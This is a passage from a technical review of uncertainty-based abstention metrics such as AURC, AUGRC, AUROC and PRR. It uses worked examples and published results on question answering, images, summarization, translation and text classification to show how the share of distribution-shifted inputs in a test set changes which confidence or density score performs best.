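|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.100 | −0.171 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.192 | −0.002 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.238 | 0.275 | 0.274 | +0.008 |
| 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.374 | 0.400 | 0.409 | −0.081 |

Within a row, AUGRC and AUROC always rank the two scores in the same order because e is the same for both scores, so the crossover points are also the same. The gap between the scores differs in size. At π = 0.95, the density score trails by 0.081 in AUROC but by less than 0.01 in AUGRC, where most of each score's area is the part that no score can remove.

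The same thing happens with real models. Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC for entropy of 0.0069 on the in-domain images of BREEDS and 0.116 on the shifted ones, a 17-fold increase. *A Call to Reflect* gives error rates of 7.3% and 36.4% for this dataset. If the convolutional network had those error rates, the formula implies that AUROC fell only from about 0.94 to about 0.79. Much of the increase in AUGRC would then come from the model making more mistakes.

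### How a few confident errors can dominate AURC

The earliest error accounted for most of the AURC in the ten-input example, because AURC divides by the number of answered inputs only. In general, an error that enters when the model has answered t* of N inputs adds 1/t to the risk at every later step t, so its contribution to the average is

(1/N) · (1/t* + 1/(t*+1) + … + 1/N).

In a test set of 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident prediction adds 0.0075 to AURC, about 11 times the 0.0007 added by an error in the middle of the confidence ranking. For AUGRC the ratio is 2 to 1, because an error's contribution falls linearly with rank.

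This matters for mixtures because some shifted inputs get very high confidence, like the French sentences that the translation models copied. An invented test set has 980 in-domain inputs, of which the model gets 180 wrong, and 20 shifted inputs, all of which it gets wrong. The confidence score is quite good in domain but is highest on the shifted inputs. The density score is weaker in domain but ranks the shifted inputs last. Within each batch the order is random.

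| Order of answering | Confidence score | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| first | 20 shifted, 20 wrong | 500 in-domain, 60 wrong |
| next | 480 in-domain, 15 wrong | 480 in-domain, 120 wrong |
| last | 500 in-domain, 165 wrong | 20 shifted, 20 wrong |

The confidence score has the better AUROC (0.674, against 0.648 for density), but the density score has the better AURC (0.140, against 0.172 for confidence; lower is better). The 20 shifted inputs are only 10% of the errors, but they account for 57% of the confidence score's AURC.

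The two metrics also switch from confidence to density at different points. With no shifted inputs, confidence wins on both, with an AURC of 0.079 against 0.139 for density. If shifted inputs are added one at a time, always at the same end of each order, density starts to win on AURC at the twelfth, when they make up 1.2% of the test set. It starts to win on AUROC at the 26th, at 2.6%. A researcher whose test set has 2% shifted inputs would therefore get a different winner from each metric.

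Excess AURC subtracts the area of a perfect ranking, which is the same for both scores, so it can't change their order here. It still depends on the error rate. A random score has an excess AURC of 0.095 when e is 10% and 0.307 when e is 40%.

Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They compared two systems, and the one with the higher accuracy and the better ranking had the worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors were very confident, and these caused the first peaks in its risk curve and were enough to raise the area significantly. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. When 13 scores were ranked on each of six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

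They conclude that AURC gives confident errors too much weight. They object to averaging selective risk over all thresholds, but not to reporting it at one fixed threshold, where it tells users how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong. Their case is convincing where the most confident errors are label noise. But if those errors are shifted inputs, a system with a strict threshold will still answer them, and a metric that gives them little weight would also be misleading. It is worth checking which inputs these are before deciding that AURC overweights them.

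### When two curves cross

Neither area shows which score is better at the coverage a user needs. The selective risks in the invented test set are as follows.

| Coverage | Risk, confidence | Risk, density | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 12.0% | density |
| 20% | 12.8% | 12.0% | density |
| 30% | 9.6% | 12.0% | confidence |
| 50% | 7.0% | 12.0% | confidence |
| 80% | 16.8% | 16.9% | confidence |
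| 90% | 18.6% | 17.8% | density |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | tie |

The curves cross twice, at coverages of 22% and 81%. At low coverage, the confidence score does worse because it ranks shifted inputs near the top. Between the crossings, it is ahead because its better ranking of in-domain inputs outweighs that weakness. Above 81%, the density score is ahead because the inputs it still rejects include all 20 shifted ones. A moderation team that can review 10% of comments would do better with the density score here, even though AUROC favours confidence. AURC favours density, but the confidence score is better for a system that answers only half its inputs.

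Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so the curves cross at the same two points whichever risk is plotted. AURC and AUGRC differ only in how much weight they give each coverage level. For example, at 10% coverage the confidence score is worse by 10.5 percentage points of selective risk, but by only about one point of generalized risk.

Crossings can also occur without density scores. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to reject. On the toxicity dataset ParaDetox, using that output gave a lower risk than using the same network's MSP at 70% coverage (12 versus 16, unnormalized) but a higher risk at 85% (61 versus 32). The evidence is weak, though, because they trained separate models for each coverage and the standard deviations were between 8 and 28.

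### Two definitions of PRR, and where the curve stops

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) and *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* both use the version of PRR that averages over the remaining outputs. Both cite Malinin's earlier work for the metric.

A paper's random baseline shows which definition of the curve the paper uses. If the curve counts errors over all inputs, random rejection gives a falling line, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out. The line is flat if the curve averages errors over the remaining outputs.

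For right-or-wrong answers, averaging over the remaining outputs gives

PRR = (e − AURC) / (e − AURC of a perfect ranking).

At a fixed mixture, this version of PRR always ranks scores in the same order as AURC, while the oracle version always ranks them in the same order as AUROC. Two papers that use different versions of PRR could therefore rank the same two scores differently on the same data.

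Where the curve ends also matters. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies language-model agents that defer when they are uncertain, computes PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%, on the grounds that excessive rejection can artificially inflate quality. The next table applies each variant to the invented test set.

| Metric | Confidence | Density | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.674 | 0.648 | confidence |
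| PRR, errors over all inputs | 0.35 | 0.30 | confidence |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.072 | 0.076 | confidence |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.172 | 0.140 | density |
| PRR, remaining outputs only | 0.16 | 0.34 | density |
| the same, up to 50% rejection | 0.32 | 0.25 | confidence |
| the same, up to 10% rejection | 0.16 | 0.40 | density |

Stopping at 50% rejection removes the low-coverage range, where the 20 confident errors hurt the confidence score most, so confidence wins again. Stopping at 10% leaves only the range above the second crossing, and density wins. Truncation is sensible if no real system would reject more than the limit, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for similar cases. But the choice of limit can change which score wins, so truncated and full PRRs are not interchangeable.

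### Graded quality

A translation or summary is rarely just right or wrong. Vashurin and colleagues measure quality with automatic metrics such as AlignScore and COMET for most tasks, and with accuracy for multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems. Computing AUROC on graded outputs requires a quality threshold below which an output counts as an error. Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have chosen this threshold quite arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers incomparable. PRR needs no threshold. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which runs its experiments with the same software, also uses PRR as its primary metric.

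When quality is graded, a metric's response to the mixture also depends on the error threshold. Suppose in-domain outputs have a quality of 0.9 or 0.7, equally often, and shifted outputs have a quality of 0.3 or 0.1. A perfect shift detector again orders outputs from the same source at random. With a threshold of 0.5, every shifted output is an error and every in-domain output is correct, so the detector's AUROC is 1 under any mixture. With a threshold of 0.8, half the in-domain outputs are also errors, and the AUROC is 0.83 in an equal mixture.

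The same detector has a PRR over the remaining outputs of 0.83 in an equal mixture but only 0.48 when 10% of the outputs are shifted. When few outputs are shifted, more of a perfect ranking's possible gain comes from separating outputs of quality 0.9 from those of quality 0.7, which the detector can't do. PRR avoids the arbitrary threshold, but it still depends on how much of the variation in quality is between the two sources rather than within them.

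### Sums, and which inputs count toward coverage

Vazhentsev and colleagues sum the risks, so their area grows with the number of test inputs. For MSP on one of their models, it is 71 on ToxiGen, which has about 900 test inputs, and 3,529 on Amazon reviews, which has about 29,600. Dividing by the number of inputs gives roughly 0.08 and 0.12, which reduces a 50-fold difference to a factor of 1.5. Summing doesn't affect comparisons between scores on the same dataset. But if a researcher builds mixtures by adding shifted inputs to a fixed in-domain set, the sum rises partly because the test set is larger.

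The other convention, used in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), counts every accepted shifted input as an error but defines coverage as the fraction of in-domain inputs that the model accepts. Coverage therefore reaches 100% once the model has accepted every in-domain input, even if it has rejected all the shifted ones. As a result, a score that ranks all shifted inputs last gets the same area at every mixture. In the invented test set, that area is 0.139 for the density score. Its ordinary AURC is 0.140 with 20 shifted inputs and 0.287 with 980, because ordinary coverage reaches 100% only after the model has accepted the shifted inputs too.

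Li and colleagues' definition suits an operator who wants to serve a given share of legitimate users and can reject any number of unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary definition suits a team with a fixed reviewing budget. If half the traffic is shifted and the team can review only a tenth of all traffic, the model will have to answer many shifted inputs whichever uncertainty score is used.

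## What happens when researchers vary the mixture on purpose?

Two experiments varied the share of shifted inputs in the test set and compared scores at each setting: Kamath and colleagues (2020) for question answering, and Xia and Bouganis (2022) for image classification. In the question-answering experiment, the advantage over plain confidence is largest for mixed test sets and close to zero when the inputs are all in-domain or all shifted. In the image experiment, scores built to detect shift do worse than confidence when few inputs are shifted, and as the share grows they overtake it only on some kinds of images.

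The two shapes differ partly because the question-answering model gets many shifted inputs right, while every shifted image counts as an error.

### Question answering, where many shifted inputs have correct answers

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base, an early language model that is small by current standards, to pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. The training data came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted inputs came from five other question-answering datasets. Each test set had 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from one of the other five.

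The researchers compared MSP with a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one shifted dataset, and the test used a different shifted dataset. The results are averages over all 20 such pairs of shifted datasets.

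| Score, at a shift share of one half | Area under risk-coverage curve (%) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and shifted questions | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Trained shift detector | 24.2 | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect shift detector (calculated) | 25.5 | 51% | 0% |
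| Perfect ranking | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The trained shift detector used the same inputs as the calibrator but learned to tell SQuAD questions from the others. It did worse than MSP on all three measures.

The row for a perfect shift detector is calculated from the published accuracies, not measured in an experiment. The detector answers the SQuAD questions first, in random order. Answering all of them gives 50% coverage at 81% accuracy, so coverage can rise by only about one more percentage point before accuracy falls to 80%. That coverage is still slightly higher than MSP's. At a 90% accuracy target, though, the perfect detector is useless, because a random selection of SQuAD answers has an expected accuracy of only 81%. So even with a fixed mixture, whether shift detection beats confidence can depend on the accuracy target.

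### Why the advantage disappears at both ends

When Kamath and colleagues varied the share of shifted questions in the test set from 0 to 1, the calibrator's lead over MSP was close to zero at both ends and largest in between. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence on shifted questions. When MSP was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on shifted questions.

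This problem is hard to see in a test set with a single source, because probabilities can still rank the answers well even when they are all higher than they should be. In a mixture, the same threshold applies to both sources. A threshold of 0.6 accepts shifted answers that are more likely wrong than right and rejects SQuAD answers just below 0.6 that are right almost four times out of five.

MSP was lower on shifted questions on average, which moved them down the ranking, but not far enough. This shortfall affects pairs of one error and one correct prediction from different sources, and there are none at either end of the sweep. When half the questions are shifted, these pairs make up 56% of all pairs if the shifted questions come from TriviaQA and 70% if they come from SearchQA, which has questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

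The breakdown by source shows where the calibrator's gain came from. Multiplying the average coverages by the average shares from each source gives approximate counts for a test set of 8,000 questions at 80% accuracy.

| Score | SQuAD questions answered | Shifted questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2,380 | 1,480 |
| Calibrator | 3,030 | 1,450 |

The calibrator answered about as many shifted questions as MSP, but about 650 more from SQuAD. With MSP, overconfident wrong answers on shifted questions made up most of the permitted errors, so the threshold had to be strict for all questions. Overconfidence under shift therefore mainly hurt users with familiar questions.

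Part of the gap in calibration comes from how SQuAD is scored. Its test questions have several accepted answers, but its training questions have only one each, so the model looks underconfident in domain. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer at test time, MSP was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on shifted questions.

### How far this sweep supports the general rule

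The calibrator gets most of its information from the softmax probabilities and never uses the model's embeddings, so it is not a density score. Removing the probabilities lowered its coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%. Removing passage length instead lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length differs greatly between the datasets, so it probably works as a rough signal of shift. The sweep is therefore evidence that MSP has trouble with mixtures, but not that embedding distance would solve the problem.

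A shift signal may not be necessary. Kamath and colleagues also tried test-time dropout, which meant running the model 30 times per question with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the probability of the chosen answer. This average is still a confidence score, but it reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the calibrator in the table. It also takes 30 times as much computation.

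The design also complicates the result, because Kamath and colleagues changed the calibrator's training mixture together with the test mixture. At the SQuAD end, they trained and tested the calibrator only on SQuAD questions. At the other end, they trained it on one shifted dataset and tested it on another. Each point on the curve therefore belongs to a different calibrator, trained as if the developer knew the share of shifted questions in advance. A single calibrator trained on a half-shifted mixture might do worse than MSP at the ends, and the sweep can't rule that out.

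At least at the midpoint, the training mixture explains only part of the gain. The calibrator trained on SQuAD alone beat MSP by 5.4 points in coverage at 80% accuracy, compared with 7.8 points for the calibrator trained on the mixture.

### An equal mixture of questions is not an equal mixture of errors

The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, 48% of TriviaQA questions and 18% of SearchQA questions. With half the test set shifted, the error share formula gives the following values. The last column is the AUROC of a perfect shift detector.

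| Shifted dataset | Error rate on shifted questions | Error share ω | Shifted share of correct answers κ | Perfect shift detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52% | 73% | 37% | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 55% | 74% | 36% | 0.69 |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 75% | 35% | 0.70 |
| NewsQA | 60% | 76% | 33% | 0.71 |
| SearchQA | 82% | 81% | 18% | 0.81 |

In every case, about three quarters or more of the errors fall on shifted questions. The errors would split evenly if shifted questions made up only 27% of the test set with TriviaQA, or 19% with SearchQA. A density score could improve the most on SearchQA, because the model gets so few of its questions right.

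Some of these errors may be correct answers that were scored as wrong. Kamath and colleagues trained the calibrator on NewsQA, then examined 100 of the TriviaQA errors to which it gave the highest confidence. In 62% of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or selected a slightly different span from the reference answer. On HotpotQA the figure was 34%. These rates don't apply to all errors, because the samples include only those with the highest confidence, but those errors count most in AURC.

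### Images, where every shifted input is an error

Xia and Bouganis varied the share of shifted inputs in the test set for a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes. They pooled several shifted datasets and also tested two groups of them separately. The "close" group had photographs of objects, animals and plants outside the 200 classes, including some classes chosen because they resemble those 200. The "far" group had textures, random noise and two kinds of medical images.

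Xia and Bouganis mainly measured the area under the risk-recall curve, where recall is the fraction of correct in-domain predictions that the system accepts. They also measured risk at 95% recall, for which a developer can set the threshold using only labelled in-domain data. In their appendix, they report similar relative results with ordinary AURC, although the gaps were harder to see.

MSP was best when few images were shifted. As the share of shifted images grew, ViM and Energy improved relative to MSP, and both overtook it on far images. They were worse than MSP on close images at every share tested, and on the full pool at most shares.

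The crossovers calculated earlier for their ResNet-50 were in AUROC. The same published results also give crossovers at a recall of 95%. Let F be the fraction of a given kind of error that the system accepts at that recall. Both scores accept the same number of correct predictions there, so the one that accepts fewer errors has the lower risk. The crossover with MSP for another score S is

π* / (1 − π*) = e_in · (F_in,S − F_in,MSP) / (F_out,MSP − F_out,S).

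When the shifted images are textures, MSP accepts 52% of in-domain errors and 37% of textures, while ViM accepts 78% and 8%. In a set of 1,000 images that includes 100 textures, MSP accepts about 126 errors and ViM about 141, counting accepted textures as errors. With 200 textures, MSP accepts about 153 and ViM about 134. The two scores accept the same number of errors when textures make up 15% of the set, but their AUROCs are equal at 25%.

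The next table applies both calculations to simple averages over the datasets in each group. Xia and Bouganis don't report these derived values, which may not match the plotted sweeps exactly because pooling gives larger datasets more weight.

| Shifted images | ViM, by AUROC | ViM, at 95% recall | Energy, by AUROC | Energy, at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far group | 29% | 18% | 31% | 14% |
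| Close group | never | never | never | never |
| All nine datasets | 58% | 49% | 60% | 30% |

In both the calculation and the sweeps, the advantage exists for far images but not for close ones. But for the nine datasets together, Energy's crossover halves from 60% to 30% when the measure changes. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a recall of 95% is a lenient setting that accepts almost every correct prediction. A developer shouldn't assume that a crossover found with one measure holds for another.

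How different the shifted images look to a person is also only a rough guide to which score will do better. Frames from colonoscopy videos look nothing like ImageNet images, yet MSP separated them from correct predictions slightly better than ViM (0.958 against 0.944), so ViM would not overtake it whatever the mixture. ViM does overtake MSP at 25% on ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs selected to fool a network of the same general type.

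### What changes with the cost, the network and the choice of confidence score

Xia and Bouganis also held the shift share at one half and varied β, the relative penalty for an accepted in-domain mistake. MSP was again best when in-domain mistakes dominated the risk. The table of AUROCs implies that on far images, ViM is better than MSP unless an accepted in-domain mistake is penalized more than 2.4 times as heavily as an accepted shifted image. Over all nine datasets, ViM is better only if an accepted shifted image is penalized at least 1.4 times as heavily as an accepted mistake. On the close group, ViM is worse than MSP at both tasks, so no penalty ratio would make it the better choice.

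The AUROC crossover also depends on the network architecture. Xia and Bouganis trained three architectures on the same 200 classes, and their results, averaged over the nine shifted datasets, give quite different crossovers.

| Network | In-domain error rate | ViM overtakes MSP | Energy overtakes MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.0% | 58% | 60% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.4% | never | 92% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.2% | never | never |

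These error rates are similar, so the difference comes from small changes in how well each score detects shifted images. On the MobileNetV2, Energy led MSP by only 0.14 percentage points, too little for the 92% value to mean much. Xia and Bouganis averaged five training runs per network and warn of considerable variation between runs, especially on noise and one of the medical datasets. The 15% crossover for noise is therefore less certain than its large AUROC gap suggests.

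Xia and Bouganis also cover the Mahalanobis distance in their appendix, where it performed poorly except on one larger pretrained network. They suggest that this network's different normalization may explain the exception. If so, whether a density score has any advantage under shift depends partly on the network's training.

SIRC, the researchers' own hybrid, performed best most consistently in the sweeps. It adjusts a confidence score with information from the embedding. The version that combines entropy with the embedding part of ViM did worse than MSP only when in-domain mistakes dominated. The calculated point at which it overtakes MSP is a shift share of about 1% for far images and 6% for close ones.

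However, some of that advantage comes from replacing MSP with entropy. Entropy alone detected the shifted images better than MSP on all nine datasets, with almost no loss on in-domain errors. On close images, SIRC led MSP by 0.78 percentage points of AUROC and entropy alone led by 0.63, so the embedding information added very little. On far images, SIRC led by 4.0 points and entropy by 1.1, so most of the gain came from the embedding. Comparing a hybrid with MSP alone can therefore overstate the density component's contribution, because part of the gain may come from a better confidence score.

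### What later experiments add

Kamath and colleagues varied the mixture on text but did not test an embedding-based density score. Xia and Bouganis used embeddings, but only on images. Neither study therefore shows at which mixture an embedding-density hybrid would start to outperform confidence on a language task. Two later studies help explain the image results, although their main comparisons keep the test mixture fixed.

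Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) tested on equal numbers of in-domain and shifted images but penalised accepting a shifted image three times as heavily as an in-domain mistake. In terms of AUROC, this weights the errors like a test set with 75% shifted images and equal penalties. Such a weighting should favour shift detectors.

With a classifier of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, Energy had a lower (better) area than MSP in all 17 comparisons. With an ImageNet classifier, it had a higher area on seven of the eight shifted datasets. The mixture and the costs were the same in both cases, so the reversal must come from the networks and the datasets. Predicting which score will do better therefore requires measurements of the particular model as well as the share of shifted inputs.

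Their experiments also varied the mixture used for training. One of their methods learns to reject from a "wild" sample, an unlabelled mixture of the kind a deployed system might collect. In the first experiment, 90% of this sample was shifted, but the shifted images came from a different dataset than those in the test. The method had the lowest area in three of ten comparisons. In the second, only 10% was shifted, but the shifted images came from the same dataset as those in the test, and the method had the lowest area in five of seven comparisons.

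Since two things changed at once, the experiments can't isolate the effect of the training mixture. They suggest that a few examples of the shift in the test set can help more than many examples of a different shift. Kamath and colleagues found something similar. Adding 2,000 questions from the test's shifted dataset to the model's own training and relying on MSP gave an area of 16.4, compared with 17.9 for the calibrator (lower is better). With questions from a different shifted dataset, the calibrator did better, with 18.5 compared with 19.6 for MSP.

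Such retraining also changes the mixture of errors. Training on 2,000 SearchQA questions raised the model's accuracy on that dataset from 18% to 60%. In an equal mixture, shifted questions then account for 69% of the errors instead of 81%, although the test questions are the same.

Li and colleagues (2026) compared near and far shifts using newer networks and more scores. Used alone, the Mahalanobis distance had a larger, and therefore worse, area than MSP on both kinds of shift, for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gap was smallest on far shifts from ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis distance had an area of 0.099 and MSP had 0.098. ViM beat MSP only on far shifts from CIFAR-100, with 0.359 against 0.368. A density score therefore doesn't always win, even on far shifts.

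Their results show why near and far shifts need the same shift share for a fair comparison. On ImageNet, MSP had a much lower area on far shifts than on near ones (0.098 against 0.241), as one would expect if far images are easier to detect. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, at 0.368 for far and 0.203 for near. The near and far test sets combine different datasets, so they can differ in how many shifted images they contain. More shifted images in the far set could raise its area even if each image were easier to reject. Xia and Bouganis avoided this problem by plotting near and far images against the same range of shift shares.

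## What do published comparisons on text show?

Unlike the two sweeps, most comparisons on text report results for only one mixture, and some don't specify it. The mixture still affects which score looks best, and readers can often work out how from the published numbers.

### Rated summaries from four sources

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* tests embedding distance on generated summaries. The researchers fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. They then used it to summarize 100 texts from each of four sources: XSum, CNN/DailyMail news articles, personal stories from Reddit, and SAMSum chat dialogues. Three raters scored the quality of each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. Every source except XSum is shifted, so π = 0.75.

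Their density score is a relative Mahalanobis distance. They fitted one Gaussian to embeddings from XSum and a second to embeddings from C4, a broad collection of web pages, and subtracted one distance from the other:

U_RMD(x) = MD_XSum(x) − MD_C4(x).

A higher score means the text looks less like XSum relative to general web text. The input version uses the article's embedding, and the output version uses the summary's.

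The researchers compared scores by their Kendall rank correlation with quality. Leaving ties aside, this is the fraction of summary pairs that a score orders correctly minus the fraction it orders incorrectly. For predictions that are either right or wrong, rather than graded by quality, the analogous measure is 2 × AUROC − 1. The rank sum in the table is a hybrid score that adds the percentile ranks of perplexity and output distance.

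| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (top rating = 1) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Rank sum | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

In domain, perplexity does far better than both distances. With all four sources pooled, both distances beat perplexity, and the rank sum does best. The columns in between complicate what looks like the usual rule.

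### Where the pooled lead comes from

Input distance barely predicts summary quality within any single source, yet it outperforms perplexity on the pooled set. This is possible because about 75% of the pairs in the pooled set compare summaries from two different sources. Half of all pairs compare a summary of a news article with a summary of a Reddit story or a dialogue. The model summarizes news much better, so a score that only separates news from the other sources ranks most of those pairs correctly.

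If ties are ignored, the published correlations can be roughly split into those for pairs from the same source and those for pairs from different sources. Perplexity averages 0.15 within sources, which implies about 0.35 across them. Input distance averages 0.03 within sources and about 0.44 across them, so its pooled result comes almost entirely from mixing sources, and it would be useless on XSum alone.

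Output distance differs in that, on Reddit stories and dialogues, it also ranks summaries from the same source better than perplexity does. Density keeps its lead on a test set made up entirely of dialogues, unlike in the image tests with only shifted inputs, so that kind of shift has no upper crossover.

The evidence for this is fairly limited because each source has only 100 summaries. With a sample that small, chance would often produce a correlation of up to about 0.13 in either direction. The gap on SAMSum (0.314 against 0.068) is probably real, but the gap on Reddit is less certain, and the two scores are nearly equal on CNN/DailyMail.

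A likely reason for the result is that output distance measures more than shift. The researchers suggest that bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the reference summaries. In one of their examples, the model summarized a CNN/DailyMail story about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police as "All images are copyrighted." The sentence is fluent, so its tokens may well have had high probabilities, but it looks nothing like a news summary. Input distance also has very little correlation with quality within sources, which again suggests that the useful information is in the output.

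The researchers also tested a separate model that judges whether the article implies the summary, and it helped with this mixture too. It reached 0.381 on the pooled set, almost the same as output distance, and 0.337 on XSum, where output distance reached only 0.053. The second model takes much more compute to run, but its results show that perplexity's weakness on a mixture isn't by itself a reason to choose density.

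### A better shift detector can rank quality worse

The same experiment directly tested whether better shift detection leads to better selection. The researchers trained a logistic regression to tell XSum embeddings from web-page embeddings. On input embeddings, it separated CNN/DailyMail from XSum with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance. But its pooled correlation with quality was 0.233, lower than for the relative distance (0.336) or perplexity (0.300).

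The classifier gave CNN/DailyMail articles similar scores to Reddit stories and dialogues, although the model summarized CNN/DailyMail almost as well as XSum. The relative distance placed CNN/DailyMail between XSum and the other two, which matches the order of average summary quality. A system that must decide which inputs to answer needs to know how far each one has shifted from the training data, and a classifier that sharply separates training data from everything else loses that information.

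Which uncertainty score looks best also depends on how quality is measured. Under human ratings, output distance had a larger area under the quality-abstention curve than perplexity (0.474 against 0.458; higher is better). Under ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, the two tied at 0.221. ROUGE-1 also made the near shift to CNN/DailyMail look almost as damaging as the far shift to SAMSum (0.226 against 0.210), whereas human raters scored the CNN/DailyMail summaries much higher. This happened because CNN/DailyMail reference summaries have several sentences while XSum's typically have one, so a good short summary can share few words with its reference.

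### Translation, where shifted inputs are often easy

In the same paper's translation experiment, the winner was different. Input distance worked better than output distance, so the researchers used it for their main comparison. A model trained on English–French data from WMT15, a shared translation task, translated 1,000 sentences from each of ten test sets. The researchers measured quality with BLEURT, a learned metric whose scores range from 0 to 1. Some of the test sets are listed below, with the AUROC of input distance for detecting each shift.

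| Test set | Average quality | Detection AUROC | Perplexity and quality | Input distance and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out WMT15 data | 0.674 | – | 0.309 | 0.147 |
| News (2014) | 0.731 | 0.798 | 0.337 | 0.091 |
| Law | 0.781 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.197 |
| Medical | 0.643 | 0.840 | 0.224 | 0.013 |
| IT | 0.588 | 0.959 | 0.225 | −0.060 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 0.969 | 0.227 | 0.098 |
| Koran | 0.491 | 0.957 | 0.222 | −0.071 |
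| All ten sets | 0.636 | – | 0.286 | 0.195 |

Input distance does worse than perplexity even on the pooled set, although only one of the ten sets is in-domain under the strictest definition. Shift doesn't predict translation quality well enough. Input distance detects the 2014 news sentences fairly reliably, but the model translates them better than its own held-out data. Each of those good translations that input distance ranks low hurts its score, just like the correct shifted predictions in the earlier formula.

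Perplexity also keeps much of its correlation with quality on shifted sentences here. The correlation drops from 0.309 on held-out data to about 0.22 on the Koran, while in summarization it drops from 0.256 to 0.068 on dialogues.

The rank sum of perplexity and input distance has the highest pooled correlation, at 0.361. Its gain over perplexity alone comes entirely from comparisons between sets. Within sets, both scores average 0.30. For pairs of sentences from different sets, which make up 90% of all pairs, the implied correlations are about 0.37 for the rank sum and 0.28 for perplexity. A density score that on its own does worse than perplexity can therefore still improve results when combined with it, as long as it helps with pairs that perplexity gets wrong.

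Which of the two single scores does better also depends on coverage. Perplexity gives better average quality until the system abstains on about 65% of sentences, after which input distance does better. The researchers conclude that perplexity is better at rejecting near shifts and input distance at rejecting somewhat farther ones.

The law set may also contribute to density's lead at low coverage. Its sentences have even lower distances from the training data than the held-out sentences do, and the model translates them best. A strict distance threshold would keep many of them, even though the experiment counts the set as shifted.

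The areas under the two curves are almost equal, at 0.627 for perplexity and 0.623 for input distance, even though the rank correlations clearly differ. Like AURC, this area averages over the remaining outputs, so it gives extra weight to the strict settings where input distance does well.

### Eight classification datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two language models of about 110 million parameters, ELECTRA and BERT, on eight classification datasets. Five concern toxic or hateful language, two concern sentiment, and one contains newsgroup posts labeled by topic. The researchers didn't construct a mixture of shifted and in-domain inputs. Most of the test sets came with the datasets, so the share of shifted inputs is nominally zero, but nobody knows how many test inputs are unusual. For the Twitter dataset, the researchers built a test set from posts on which annotators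 disagreed, so it contains far more ambiguous inputs than ordinary traffic would.

The table gives the ELECTRA results as unnormalized areas under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better), averaged over five training runs. The last column measures shift between the training and test sets, which the next part examines.

| Dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis | Hybrid | Mahalanobis relative to MSP | Measured shift (F1) |
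|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 | −56% | 0.02 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 | −7% | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 | 95 | −10% | 0.69 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 878 | +3% | 0.35 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | +2% | 0.66 |
| 20 News Groups | 433 | 436 | 383 | +1% | 0.08 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 459 | 434 | +3% | 0.00 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 | +33% | 0.75 |

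The two single scores differ clearly only in the two most extreme cases. The Mahalanobis distance cuts the area by more than half on ParaDetox and raises it by a third on Amazon reviews. Most of the other differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

Which score does better also depends on the model. On Jigsaw, the Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP with ELECTRA, with a 10% smaller area, but worse with BERT, with a 29% larger one. The order reversed on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, where the distance was 3% worse with ELECTRA and 7% better with BERT.

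The hybrid is more dependable than either single score. With ELECTRA, it has the smallest area on six of the eight datasets and is within 2% of MSP on the other two. The largest gain is on 20 News Groups, where the two single scores are almost equal. They presumably detect different mistakes there, since combining them would not help otherwise.

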